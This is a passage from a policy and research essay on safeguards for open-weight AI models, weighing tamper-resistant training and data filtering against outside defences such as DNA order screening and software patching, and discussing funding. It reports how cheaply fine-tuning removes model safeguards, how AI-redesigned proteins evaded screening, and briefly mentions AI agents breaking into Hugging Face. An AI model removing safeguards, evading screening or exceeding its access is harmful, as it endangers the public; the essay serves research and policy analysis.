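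Theft is harder to answer. The July letter warns that closed models "can be breached". A thief who copied the weights would escape the monitoring, filters and account bans, leaving only the safeguards inside the weights. Developers of closed models therefore also have a reason to care about tamper resistance, but a modest one, since anyone able to steal a frontier model could probably also pay to retrain it.

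Rivals can also copy much of a closed model's ability without touching its weights, by training on its answers. Amodei thinks this distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, and he wants the government to crack down on it when it happens on an industrial scale. If he is right, the lag is short partly because rivals distill closed models, and keeping weights closed achieves less than it appears to unless large-scale distillation is also controlled.

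In a reply to Amodei, antirez, who created the Redis database, argues that open weights are the mildest of AI's risks and that the first serious accident will probably happen inside a leading laboratory while it tests a new model. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits that description. But misuse by outsiders is a separate danger, and it isn't necessarily small even if laboratory accidents are a larger one.

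Of the drawbacks of closed weights, concentration is the one a capability threshold does least to avoid. Thinking Machines worries that, without strong open models, only a few companies would know how to train and deploy advanced AI, and everyone else would be less able to understand or govern it. A threshold leaves the cassava model unaffected today, but ordinary models keep getting more capable, and Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues. A fixed threshold would then cover more and more of what researchers and small companies use. Developers could avoid this by moving the threshold with the frontier and publishing each model once it was some months out of date, but this would eventually release every dangerous ability.

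### What a short lag means for tamper resistance

If keeping weights closed gives only a few months of protection, anything longer has to come from the open models themselves or from defences elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues, who work at a company that releases both open and closed models, share this view. They write that developers will probably need two things to keep publishing weights safely: a society better able to withstand attacks, and new methods such as ways to stop users from tuning a model towards certain tasks. They cite TAR and self-destructing models as examples of such methods.

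The same short lag reduces what one developer can gain from tamper resistance. An attacker who can't unlock one open model may already have another, or can wait for one. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo followed on 1 December with a lower score. Even a perfect safeguard in Ergo wouldn't have stopped anyone willing to use Kimi. Protecting Kimi perfectly would have helped only until an unprotected model caught up, and Raschka puts the two models about three months apart.

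The safeguard could also be weaker. At the rates used in the argument about falling costs, removal would initially have to cost $27,000 to $740,000 to stay above $10,000 for three years, but only $11,000 to $16,000 to stay above it for four months. That is still 55 to 80 times the $200 estimate, but it is much easier to achieve, and the benefit is correspondingly small.

The benefit would be larger if the few leading open-weight developers all adopted tamper resistance. Hedlin writes that most of the capable open models are Chinese, citing GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Z.AI, which makes GLM 5.3, has at least backed a risk framework that recommends combining safeguards in the model with measures outside it.

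## Defending against misuse outside the model

Neither closed weights nor any tested safeguard is likely to keep a dangerous ability from competent attackers for more than a few months, so people who want to misuse it will probably get it, whatever any one developer decides. Supporters of downstream defence conclude that defenders should focus on the steps an attacker must still take after getting a model's help, such as buying DNA or breaking into a computer with outdated software.

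### Why a model can't judge every request

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for defending against misuse outside the model in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay published in AI as Normal Technology. A phishing email might say only that a deadline is close and the reader needs to open an attachment. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model never receives, so the model could refuse every phishing email only by refusing to write any emails. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites can stop the attack because they check the attachment or link.

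Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biology. They argue that most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask concerns ordinary laboratory work, and that the hard steps are getting materials, growing a pathogen safely and spreading it. If they are right, even refusals that nobody could remove would miss much of the misuse. The argument has less force against data filtering, since O'Brien and colleagues removed specialist papers without visibly harming their models' general ability. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues that some protections work best in the model and others outside it, and that blanket statements either way don't help.

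*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) provides a framework for this approach. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. Society can make a harmful use harder or riskier to attempt, stop the attempt from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. For attacks on power or water systems, that could mean agreements to prosecute attackers across borders, AI-assisted network defence, and backup equipment with plans for quick repair. The paper proposes adaptation as a complement to safeguards in models. It also lists unlearning among the safeguards that are harder to undo, but independent tests have since contradicted this.

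### Screening DNA orders

Biology has the clearest place to intervene. According to IFP's June 2026 strategy *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, almost every route to engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic relies on synthetic DNA or RNA, and a small number of companies make the complex orders. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, the supplier investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill it.

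Until late 2026, screening of synthetic DNA orders was almost entirely voluntary. On 5 November the White House issued a national screening policy, 15 months after the deadline in a presidential order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers' identity, keep records for at least eight years, and run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) through software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. An institution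 that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy binds only buyers with federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25 per cent of human-pathogen research in the United States has no federal money. The policy probably misses a larger share of deliberate misuse, because a lone attacker is unlikely to hold a federal grant. Suppliers can stop such a person only if they screen all their customers, which the policy encourages but doesn't require.

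The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in January, would require every DNA synthesis supplier to screen orders, with fines of up to $750,000 for organisations. But *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* (2026) points out that the bill regulates the sale of benchtop machines but not what buyers make with them. The White House policy is therefore stricter about machines, though it covers fewer people. NTI wants Congress to merge the Senate bill with one in the House, pass the result early in 2027 and give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. Even on that timetable, universal screening would probably not start before 2028.

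### What screening misses

*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports that the 36 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which agree to screen, hold about 80 per cent of the world market. IFP estimates that roughly 80 per cent of suppliers must screen to reduce the risk meaningfully, but the consortium's market share doesn't show what proportion of suppliers screen, and an attacker would look for companies outside the consortium. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* adds that there is no agreed way to check whether a company that claims to screen does so effectively.

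Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030 (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80 per cent screen and nine in ten of those recognise the sequence, 72 per cent of suppliers would catch a dangerous order. Someone who picked a supplier at random would still have a 28 per cent chance of getting past, and someone who knew which suppliers don't screen would face no obstacle. Both IFP and Sentinel Bio therefore want outsiders to remain unsure which suppliers screen. If suppliers also report dangerous orders, a buyer who guesses wrong may have to deal with the police.

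Screening software can also miss threats. Most of it looks for resemblance to known pathogens and toxins, and a study led by researchers at Microsoft and the biosecurity organisation IBBIS used open-source AI tools to redesign proteins of concern so that screening missed them. The Senate bill asks NIST to research software that predicts what a sequence does, but doesn't require suppliers to use it. Short orders are another weakness. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about dangerous sequences divided among many small orders, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*. Monrad and colleagues agree that, because of new assembly techniques, screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own.

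Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in laboratories, encouraging but not requiring trade-ins, and doesn't address other ways of altering DNA. It also applies only in the United States. An international screening standard exists, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country is obliged to adopt it. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep their American customers.

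### Finding and patching software flaws

An attacker doesn't need to buy anything to exploit a flaw in software, so cybersecurity has no equivalent of the DNA supplier. Defenders have to find the flaw first, write a fix and persuade everyone who runs the software to install it.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that societies have dealt with the misuse of widely available technology before. After early computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, software makers paid people who reported flaws, built safer browsers and operating systems, and tested and patched more thoroughly, while computers stayed freely available. Tools called fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them,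 but they mainly helped defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do.

The comparison with fuzzers is only partly reassuring. Thinking Machines Lab cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws, in every major operating system and browser, and written working exploits without human guidance. A fuzzer generally only finds a flaw, and a skilled person must turn it into an attack. A model that does both supplies the skill that most amateurs lack. Past experience with fuzzers suggests that defenders can benefit from better flaw-finding, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when anyone can automate the attack as well.

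Defenders can use capable models too, as Hugging Face did when it investigated its break-in. But finding a flaw protects only those who install the fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 organisations run a faulty program and 95 per cent update it within a month. The other 5,000 are worse off in one respect, because the published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. A skilled human might have time to attack a few dozen, whereas an automated attacker could try them all.

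Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be among the under-defended. They call OpenAI's cybersecurity grants and a similar industry effort, Project Glasswing, important but insufficient, and want AI-assisted security testing extended to organisations that can't afford it. Monitoring could help those that patch slowly. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) recommends AI systems that are trained on a network's normal activity and can flag and contain unusual behaviour. This doesn't require knowing the flaw in advance, though someone still has to pay for the system and respond to its alarms.

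### Bottlenecks, speed and cost

A biological attacker needs a material that a fairly small group of companies supplies, so a government can regulate those companies. In cybersecurity, a few large software makers can release a fix for everyone, but each system's owner decides whether to install it, and no law or company can make them all do so in the same week.

Cybersecurity defences can at first be deployed faster than DNA screening. A software maker can write and distribute a fix quickly, but some machines go without it for years and new software brings new flaws. DNA screening has been slow for political reasons. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* dates the industry's first work on it to 20 years ago. Once the White House acted, it gave suppliers and laboratories less than a year to comply. The rules will still need regular revision as AI-designed sequences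 improve, so both defences require ongoing work.

The costs also fall on different people. Jason Gammack, who supplies synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays orders and sometimes means turning away revenue, and that a competitor who skips it may win the sale. A rule for all suppliers would remove that disadvantage, and many of them are asking for one. In cybersecurity, thousands of organisations have to pay, and those least able to do so are often the least protected. The public still bears some costs in both cases. NIST, for example, has to run the new DNA scheme with no guarantee of extra money.

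AI developers pay for little of the defence against misuse outside their models. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that downstream defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society". They think developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of that cost, but they know of no legal way to make them.

### Harms with no bottleneck

Synthetic child sexual abuse imagery is the clearest example of misuse that downstream defences don't cover. Making it requires no scarce materials or access to anyone else's computer, and the image is harmful as soon as it exists. Bernardi and colleagues note that people have already used open-weight models to make such images, along with fake intimate pictures of real people. Police can prosecute offenders and websites can remove images, but mostly after the harm has begun, although the threat of prosecution may deter some people.

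Narayanan and Kapoor list this imagery as an exception to their own rule and say it is important to train models to refuse requests for it. They first listed intimate images made without consent too, but withdrew that example because a model can't tell whether the person shown has consented. Many developers instead accept having their models refuse all nude images. A refusal that survived tampering would be especially valuable here, since there would be few other defenses. But the image-model protections that Li and colleagues tested were fragile, and data filtering seems to work better on specialist knowledge than on a model's tendencies.

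Even where a bottleneck exists, attackers may benefit first. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines before defences caught up. A comparable period in biology could be far deadlier, and Amodei warns that a vaccine takes years. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell conclude that restricting access to some capabilities will probably become increasingly necessary as models improve. Their position allows for downstream defences, but not as a replacement for controls on models.

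### Complements or competitors

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner offers a way to combine the two approaches. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its general availability an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can see what is coming and prepare. Toner was answering a paper co-written by Dan Hendrycks, one of TAR's authors, which proposed preventing the spread of dangerous models by controlling chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models. She thinks that permanent prevention would fail and become steadily more invasive, but she supports limited efforts to lengthen the buffer. Tamper resistance could be one of them.

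The value of a safeguard depends on how much of the delay people use to build other defences. Suppose a defence will take 24 months to build and open models will have the dangerous ability in six. Society is then exposed for 18 months. A safeguard that holds for a year after release cuts this to six months. One that holds for three years removes the exposure, but half of its protection comes after the defence is ready and adds little. If nobody is building the defence, a one-year safeguard only postpones an open-ended exposure by a year.

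In biology, the argument that model safeguards and outside defenses complement each other holds up well. Federal rules on screening DNA orders don't take full effect until October 2027, a law covering all suppliers could follow in 2028, and screening software still needs to improve. Safeguards could also protect screening itself by making it harder to use open biological models to disguise dangerous sequences.

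The argument is weaker in cybersecurity, because defensive work never ends and defenders need the same skills as attackers. If a safeguard removed a model's ability to find and exploit flaws, hospitals and software makers would lose its help too. Delay still helps if defenders have earlier access to an equivalent closed model, but that depends on how well the developer can vet them.

The main doubt is whether anyone will use the extra time. The White House missed its deadline by more than a year, and Congress has not passed a screening law. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers. A successful safeguard might reduce the pressure on legislators by making the danger seem further away. Toner herself warns that the buffer could be too short, or that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much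 better at hacking.

The two approaches more plausibly compete for money than for people. A researcher who trains language models to resist fine-tuning can't readily switch to drafting DNA legislation or updating a hospital's computers. Some downstream work does need machine-learning skills, such as building screening software that recognises AI-designed sequences or AI systems for network defence. A private funder worried about biological misuse could pay for either approach, and a grant for one leaves less money for the other. But most of the money for downstream defence has to come from elsewhere, including DNA suppliers, hospitals and government budgets, and little of it would otherwise go to research on model safeguards.

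Model safeguards and outside defenses may compete for political attention. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments find it easier to justify burdens on AI companies than to coordinate the many agencies and owners that resilience requires. A legislature that had just passed a rule on model safeguards might think it had dealt with the problem. But The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make DNA screening mandatory. The law would cost their companies very little, but the DNA suppliers who would have to comply are also asking for it.

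## How these arguments shape funding and research agendas

There is little sign so far that the arguments against tamper resistance have changed what funders pay for, even though safeguards in the weights and defences outside the model compete mainly for money. The documented effects are on researchers, some of whom have explained in print why they changed direction or why others should.

### Advice from people who found the limits

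Rosati and colleagues expect their February 2026 paper, which contains the curvature theorem, to narrow the range of approaches that look viable. They want researchers to turn to cryptographic methods and changes in model structure "while avoiding dead ends". Rosati had built defences himself, having proposed RepNoise only two years earlier.

They name three techniques from ordinary computer security as possible replacements, but tested none of them. In hardware attestation, a chip proves what software it is running. In functional encryption, a key reveals only the result of one calculation on the data. Compiling a model could turn it into a form that is harder to edit. Rosati's later papers have followed the advice only in part. One in July returned to curvature for settings without an adversary, and one in October worked out what a guarantee against tampering would require.

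The essay on falling costs gives funders a simpler rule: safeguards should have low priority if the cost of removing them does not grow faster than model size, unless they are meant to help in some way other than by making removal expensive. It also recommends protecting large models before small ones. Aaron Maiwald mentored the essay's author and took part in the discussions behind it, and his team has since measured how the cost of removing safeguards grows in protein models.

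By those measurements, filtering the training data of protein models passes the test, with an exponent of about 1.2 to 1.5, but filtering whole documents out of a language model's training data fails it, with an exponent of about 0.9 in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments. A funder who applied the rule strictly would therefore drop document filtering, the method that has lasted longest in language models.

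The rule also doesn't account for the baseline cost of removing a safeguard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one safeguard costs $1,000 to remove from a 7-billion-parameter model and has an exponent of 0.9, while another costs $1 and has an exponent of 1.5. On a model a hundred times larger, the first would cost about $63,000 to remove and the second would cost $1,000. Under the rule, the second would get the funding, even though it would not cost more to remove than the first until models exceeded 700 trillion parameters.

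EleutherAI, which trains and releases open models, has given the clearest account of why it changed its approach. O'Brien and colleagues wrote on its blog that most researchers had tried to retrofit open models with techniques designed for models behind an interface, and that fine-tuning trivially bypassed the resulting safeguards, even by accident. They chose to start with the training data instead. They published this work in 2025, before the theorem existed, so the failure of earlier safeguards under fine-tuning prompted the change.

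### An agenda with 16 problems

Casper and colleagues have written the fullest research agenda for open-weight safety. They list 16 open problems in five groups, which cover the stages from a model's training data to its use after release.

| Group | Problems | One of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Curating training data | 3 | How does filtering's success vary between kinds of harm? |
| Tamper-resistant training and unlearning | 3 | How can unlearning be made harder to undo? |
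| Testing models under tampering | 4 | Which modifications should testers use to estimate the worst case? |
| Staged release | 3 | Could users reconstruct the layers that a developer withholds? |
| Tracing models after release | 3 | How can a watermark survive common modifications? |

Three of the 16 problems concern post-training defences. Sceptics usually attack only the first, which is how to make unlearning more durable. The second is how to plant false beliefs about hazardous procedures in a model without side effects, and the third is how to stop a model from using hazardous information it finds with a search tool.

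The search problem also matters for data filtering. Human experts find answers in their field on the web more easily than novices do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. If so, given a browser, a filtered model would be less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered one. They knew of no direct test of this in large models, and of no tamper-resistant safeguard against such tools.

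The agenda does not rank the five groups or say how to divide money among them. Casper and colleagues compared it with four earlier surveys, all of which included data curation and tamper-resistant training. One of the surveys left out the other three groups. Post-training defences remain on the agenda despite poor results in independent tests. Casper and colleagues treat those results as a reason to look for new methods, but say that such methods may have fundamental limits.

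The 22 authors include people with a stake in nearly every side of the dispute. Dan Hendrycks helped create TAR, Peter Henderson proposed self-destructing models, Kyle O'Brien led the Deep Ignorance experiments, and Frank Rudzicz co-wrote the February theorem. Four authors work at the UK AI Security Institute and one at Hugging Face. A version of the agenda circulated in 2025, before the theorem appeared, but the two are compatible because the theorem rules out only defences that work by slowing an attacker's training.

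Casper and colleagues also read the reports accompanying the most downloaded model family that each of ten organisations released between January and October 2025. Six organisations mentioned curating data for safety, in anything from a sentence or two to a full section. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways of tracing the model after release.

Casper and colleagues suggest that developers don't report using tamper-resistance methods either because they aren't using them or because no effective ones exist yet. Developers may also use a method without reporting it. Each explanation would call for a different response. If nothing works yet, funders should pay for research. If something works and developers ignore it, more research will achieve little without rules or pressure from customers. If developers use methods without reporting them, they need to disclose more.

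Casper and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to develop strong safeguards for open models, and that researchers who work on them take a high risk for a limited reward, since any safeguard will resist only some degree of tampering. Some developers also offer no legal protection to outsiders who test their models in good faith. That leaves much of the work to public and charitable funders.

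### What funders ask for

The US Department of State's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models* (2026) is the recent funding call closest to this subject. The department posted it on 29 June 2026 and closed it on 21 July. The department offers $4 million, which it expects to divide among three awards, for American organisations to identify, evaluate and develop safeguards against misuse of chemical and biological AI models. The published summary does not specify a kind of safeguard, and the terms tamper resistance, data filtering and open weights do not appear in it. Teams working on any of these could apply, as could a team that wanted to keep its model on a server and vet its users.

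On 17 May 2026, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences closed a larger call for research on trustworthy AI, offering up to $1 million per project in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another. None of the call's three aims mentions open-weight safeguards, and they mostly concern models that pursue unintended goals. Under the second aim, however, Schmidt Sciences seeks interventions that control what AI systems learn as well as what they say, which would suit data filtering better than refusal training. It also warns applicants against proposing evaluations without arguing that they are valid, for instance that they stay robust under optimisation pressure. Tamper-resistance researchers learned a similar lesson when outsiders attacked their methods, though the call does not mention their work.

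In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience recommended that the AI Security Institute and UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, fund technical safeguards for biological AI tools. Its examples were tools that refuse to produce harmful sequences, reject requests about pathogens with high pandemic risk, or reserve some capabilities for certain users. All three safeguards would be weak in an open model, because anyone with the weights could remove the refusals and ignore the restrictions. AI Security Institute staff have since helped test filtering in protein models, but there is no evidence that the recommendation led to this work.

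The UK government announced a £5 million Challenge Fund, led by the institute, with grants of up to £200,000 for AI security research, including work on preventing misuse. Larger sums have gone to defences outside the model. *Defending against biological threats*, a UK Defence Innovation competition that closed on 10 June 2026, offered up to £2 million for ways to detect, prevent and respond to biological risks.

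In October the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reproduces the government's text, puts public funding at £100 million and company commitments at up to £200 million. The lab will first work on detecting outbreaks early and speeding up vaccines and treatments. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab is part of a £165 million national initiative and is also meant to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon.

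OpenAI and Anthropic are providing the £200 million as computing, model credits, technical support and access to their models. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that AI developers leave everyone else to pay for outside defences. It also gives vetted defenders the access to capable closed models that Hugging Face lacked when it investigated its break-in.

The lab's public funding alone is 20 times the size of the Challenge Fund, but this is weak evidence of what the government thinks of tamper resistance. Early detection and faster vaccines would be worth funding even if no AI model had ever been released, because they also protect against natural outbreaks.

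No published account shows a funder refusing, cutting or redirecting a grant because of an impossibility result or the argument from falling costs. The theorem is unlikely to have influenced Schmidt Sciences, because the funder held its first briefing for applicants on 11 March, 15 days after the date on the preprint containing the theorem. Someone may have used these arguments in private when choosing between proposals, but that is a guess.

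The one documented link between a funder and the theorem is in the paper's acknowledgements, where Rosati and colleagues thank the Center for AI Safety for a grant of computing time. Their other support came mostly from Canadian research bodies. The Center, where some of TAR's creators work, thus helped support research showing that this leading defence fails at most attack settings.

Grant size may influence which methods researchers study more than any argument does. At the price Maiwald and colleagues used, about $50 for 305 million tokens, training one model the size of those in Deep Ignorance on 550 billion tokens would cost roughly $90,000. A fair experiment needs at least two such models, which would use most of a £200,000 grant before salaries. Small grants therefore favour post-training defences, despite their weaker record, unless the funder also supplies computing, as Schmidt Sciences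 offers to do.

### Neglect and opportunity cost

Supporters of more funding can point to how few biological AI models have safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that 95 per cent of frontier language models have some safeguard, compared with 1.4 per cent of other biological AI models. Developers of these other models rarely use filters that run while a model is in use. When they add safeguards, they more often use post-training methods or filter the training data, which are the methods in dispute.

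The 1.4 per cent figure overstates the gap, because not every biological model needs safeguards. Nearly half of the models Epoch AI counted design small molecules or engineer proteins, and many of those may be useless to someone trying to make a pathogen. The share of risky models that lack safeguards would be a more useful figure.

According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI saw safeguards improve considerably over two years. It attributed most of the difference between systems to how much their developers had spent on building, testing and deploying defences. It saw more limited progress with open-weight models. This may be because less has been spent on defending them, or because spending is more effective when a developer can watch attacks and update its defences, which nobody can do with published weights.

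A field may be neglected because people have looked at it and judged it unpromising. The essay's author doubts that a few safety teams and academics can strengthen safeguards faster than the whole AI industry makes computing and training cheaper, though the author had not formally estimated the difference in funding. Even a strong safeguard would need developers around the world to adopt it, and a single developer who refused could undo much of the benefit.

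In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says her team found in tests that removing safeguards from open-weight models was trivial and cheap. She calls tamper-resistant safeguards the ideal, but says it is unclear whether anyone will ever achieve them. Her team's strategy therefore puts obstacles all along the path to an attack. It has four parts: strengthening model safeguards and controlling access, keeping dangerous materials from attackers, detecting misuse early, and responding to an attack quickly enough, and tracing it well enough, to deter the next one.

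A strategy like this does not show how much funding each part deserves. Guerra says it is very hard to test how much a model adds to the risk across a whole attack, so nobody can compare the harm prevented by a million dollars of safeguards research with that prevented by a million dollars of DNA screening. Without that comparison, the case for some spending on tamper resistance rests largely on the value of finding out whether it can work.

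Funders can save money by having outsiders attack prototype defences before funding full development. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 teams propose defences, only one of which works, and that each would cost $1 million to develop fully. Funding all 20 would cost $20 million. If outsiders can test each prototype for $50,000 and identify the one that works, the funder pays $1 million for tests and $1 million for development. If none works, the funder pays only for the tests. Real tests are less reliable, since a defence that survives one team's attacks may fail against another's, but even a test that caught most failures would save a lot of money.

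### Giving up too early, carrying on too long

*Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks*, a short position paper that its authors wrote in a day, rightly argues that work on making safeguards robust is not necessarily futile just because people can tamper with them. The paper relies on TAR's success in keeping refusals high after an attack, but outside tests have since found little benefit from TAR. It also cites ReFAT, a method that spreads a model's refusal behaviour across many parameters, so that an edit to one part is less likely to remove it.

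EleutherAI's team responded to weak refusals by removing knowledge from the training data. In the discussion under the paper, one commenter argued that this may not be possible in the long term if models can learn after release or infer hazardous facts from harmless ones, and concluded that reliable refusals are the best long-term hope. Another found it strange to imagine that AI agents would keep to their developers' rules when their owners could modify them, connect them to the internet and combine them with other models.

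The second commenter's objection is strong against the hope that safeguards will control open models indefinitely, but weaker against the more common aim of delaying misuse by a year or two, because a safeguard that eventually fails can still have been useful.

Researchers might continue with a method for too long because they have already spent years on it. Some have nonetheless examined such defences critically. Henderson helped write the first major outside test of TAR, which builds on his own idea, and Rosati published a theorem showing limits of his own method. Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, who both worked on TAR, joined Wei and colleagues in testing data filtering in biological models, and the team found that approach inadequate too. New post-training defences still appear regularly, however, and BECON's developers found that the advantage of their recent method vanished in long attacks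 on language models. A funder could guard against persisting too long by announcing, before paying for a programme, which result would end it.

### False assurance

A weak safeguard could do harm if people trusted it. Developers of biological models have already cited safeguards of this kind when publishing weights. Evo's developers wrote that they excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, for safety and security, and linked that decision to sharing the model openly. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, said they had removed its ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins.

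Claims like these describe how a developer trained a model, but the risk to the public depends on what someone can do with it afterwards. Wei and colleagues therefore built BioRiskEval, a set of tests that measure how well a model predicts viral genomes, the effects of mutations and the severity of the disease a virus causes. They run the tests after trying to recover the missing abilities by fine-tuning the model and probing its internal activity, which is how they found Evo 2's filter so easy to undo. GovAI has a slightly more favourable view of filtering, saying that it slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them.

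It is less clear how much developers rely on filtering in practice. In a discussion under a post in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, one person worried that companies treat filtering as a robust solution. The reply asked which companies, since developers of open models had published little about it. That fits Casper and colleagues' survey of model reports, in which some developers covered filtering in a few sentences, which can reassure readers but doesn't let anyone check the claim.

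Weak protection could raise the expected harm if it made developers more willing to release models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing an unprotected model would cause 10 units of harm and that a worried developer has a 50 per cent chance of releasing it. If a safeguard reduces the harm to 8 units but raises the chance of release to 80 per cent, the expected harm rises from 5 units to 6.4. At that higher chance of release, the safeguard would have to prevent more than 37.5 per cent of the harm to lower the expected harm. No study has measured whether safeguards affect release decisions in this way. In its tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI avoided the most obvious way of overrating safeguards by removing the model's refusals before judging how dangerous it was.

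Wording can mislead policymakers as well. A commenter on the position paper objected that the word "promising" might leave readers too optimistic, because nobody knew whether robust safeguards would be ready in time. If they can't be ready in time, the commenter wrote, pausing AI development might be the best option. The authors agreed that they should have made the uncertainty more explicit.

Casper and colleagues warn of "safety washing", in which developers present themselves as safer than they are. They fear that without common tests, some developers will add superficial safeguards to do well in evaluations. They discuss one partial remedy, cryptographic proof of training, which would let a developer prove that it had excluded a certain kind of data from training. Producing such a proof for a model trained on trillions of data points currently takes far too much computing. The proof would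 also cover only the training data, so it would not show how easily someone could teach the missing material back to the model.

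## What findings would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement about tamper resistance is over facts. Nobody has measured well how hard it is to break the best safeguards on a large model, how much practical help a broken model gives, or how many attackers would break the safeguards themselves. Studies could answer most of these questions within a few years. The rest of the disagreement is about values, which experiments can't settle.

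### Cost across model sizes

The argument from falling costs depends on k, the exponent that describes how fast the cost of removing a safeguard grows with model size. To measure k properly, a team would apply the same tamper-resistance method to models of at least five sizes, from about one billion to a hundred billion parameters, and train an undefended version of each for comparison. It would repeat each training run to see how much the results vary by chance, and its attackers would retune their attacks at every size.

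The defence should also reduce general performance by the same amount at every model size, because a developer can always make a model harder to retrain by damaging it more. Glarou and Jaggi checked for this by varying how strongly DETER suppressed medical text. For the same loss of general performance, their larger models withstood more fine-tuning, relative to models with filtering alone.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) instead used a form of gradient routing that gives each sensitive subject its own small, removable module. Four teams, including theirs, have compared models of different sizes, but they did not all measure the same thing.

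| Team | Model sizes (parameters) | What the team measured | Change as models grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Fine-tuning needed to undo filtering, as a share of original training | Falls |
| Roland and colleagues | 50 million to 5 billion | Removed ability still missing at release | Grows |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 113 million to 1.03 billion | Tokens needed to undo document filtering | Falls slightly |
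| Glarou and Jaggi | 113 million to 1.03 billion | Tokens needed to undo DETER | Rises fivefold |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 8 million to 3 billion | Computation needed to undo filtering in protein models | Rises |

The share of training needed for recovery rose with size in Maiwald and colleagues' models, contrary to what Rathi and Radford found. Part of the difference may come from measuring recovery as a share of training. Rathi and Radford trained their larger models on more text, so the share can fall even if the amount of fine-tuning doesn't, whereas Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens. Future studies should report the absolute amount of computation recovery takes, because that is what an attacker has to pay for.

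The answer also depends on which ability the attacker wants back. In the 650-million-parameter protein model, the $14 to $15 for full recovery applies to a group of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. By the same conversion, matching the unfiltered model cost about $4 to $6 on pathogens of concern and at most about $2 on influenza A. In the 3-billion-parameter model, restoring predictions about mutations cost roughly $16 to $24, about a third of the price of restoring the ability to fill in sequences. Between those two sizes, the mutation figures imply a k between 0.9 and 1.6. A k of 1.6 would meet the easier target in the argument from falling costs, but 0.9 would fall short of it.

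A funder should therefore look at the projected dollar cost of obtaining the most dangerous ability with the cheapest known attack, on a model of the size that worries people. The method deserves more work if that cost would stay beyond attackers' budgets until other defences are ready. Under the earlier assumptions of an attacker with $10,000 and a three-year wait, that means a cost of $27,000 to $740,000 at release. If the projection stays in the hundreds of dollars, the funder should stop supporting the method as protection against deliberate attackers.

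The study would be expensive. If a model the size of those in Deep Ignorance costs about $90,000 to train, one ten times larger would cost about $900,000 to train on the same amount of text, and its twin would cost the same.

### Open challenges with a fixed budget

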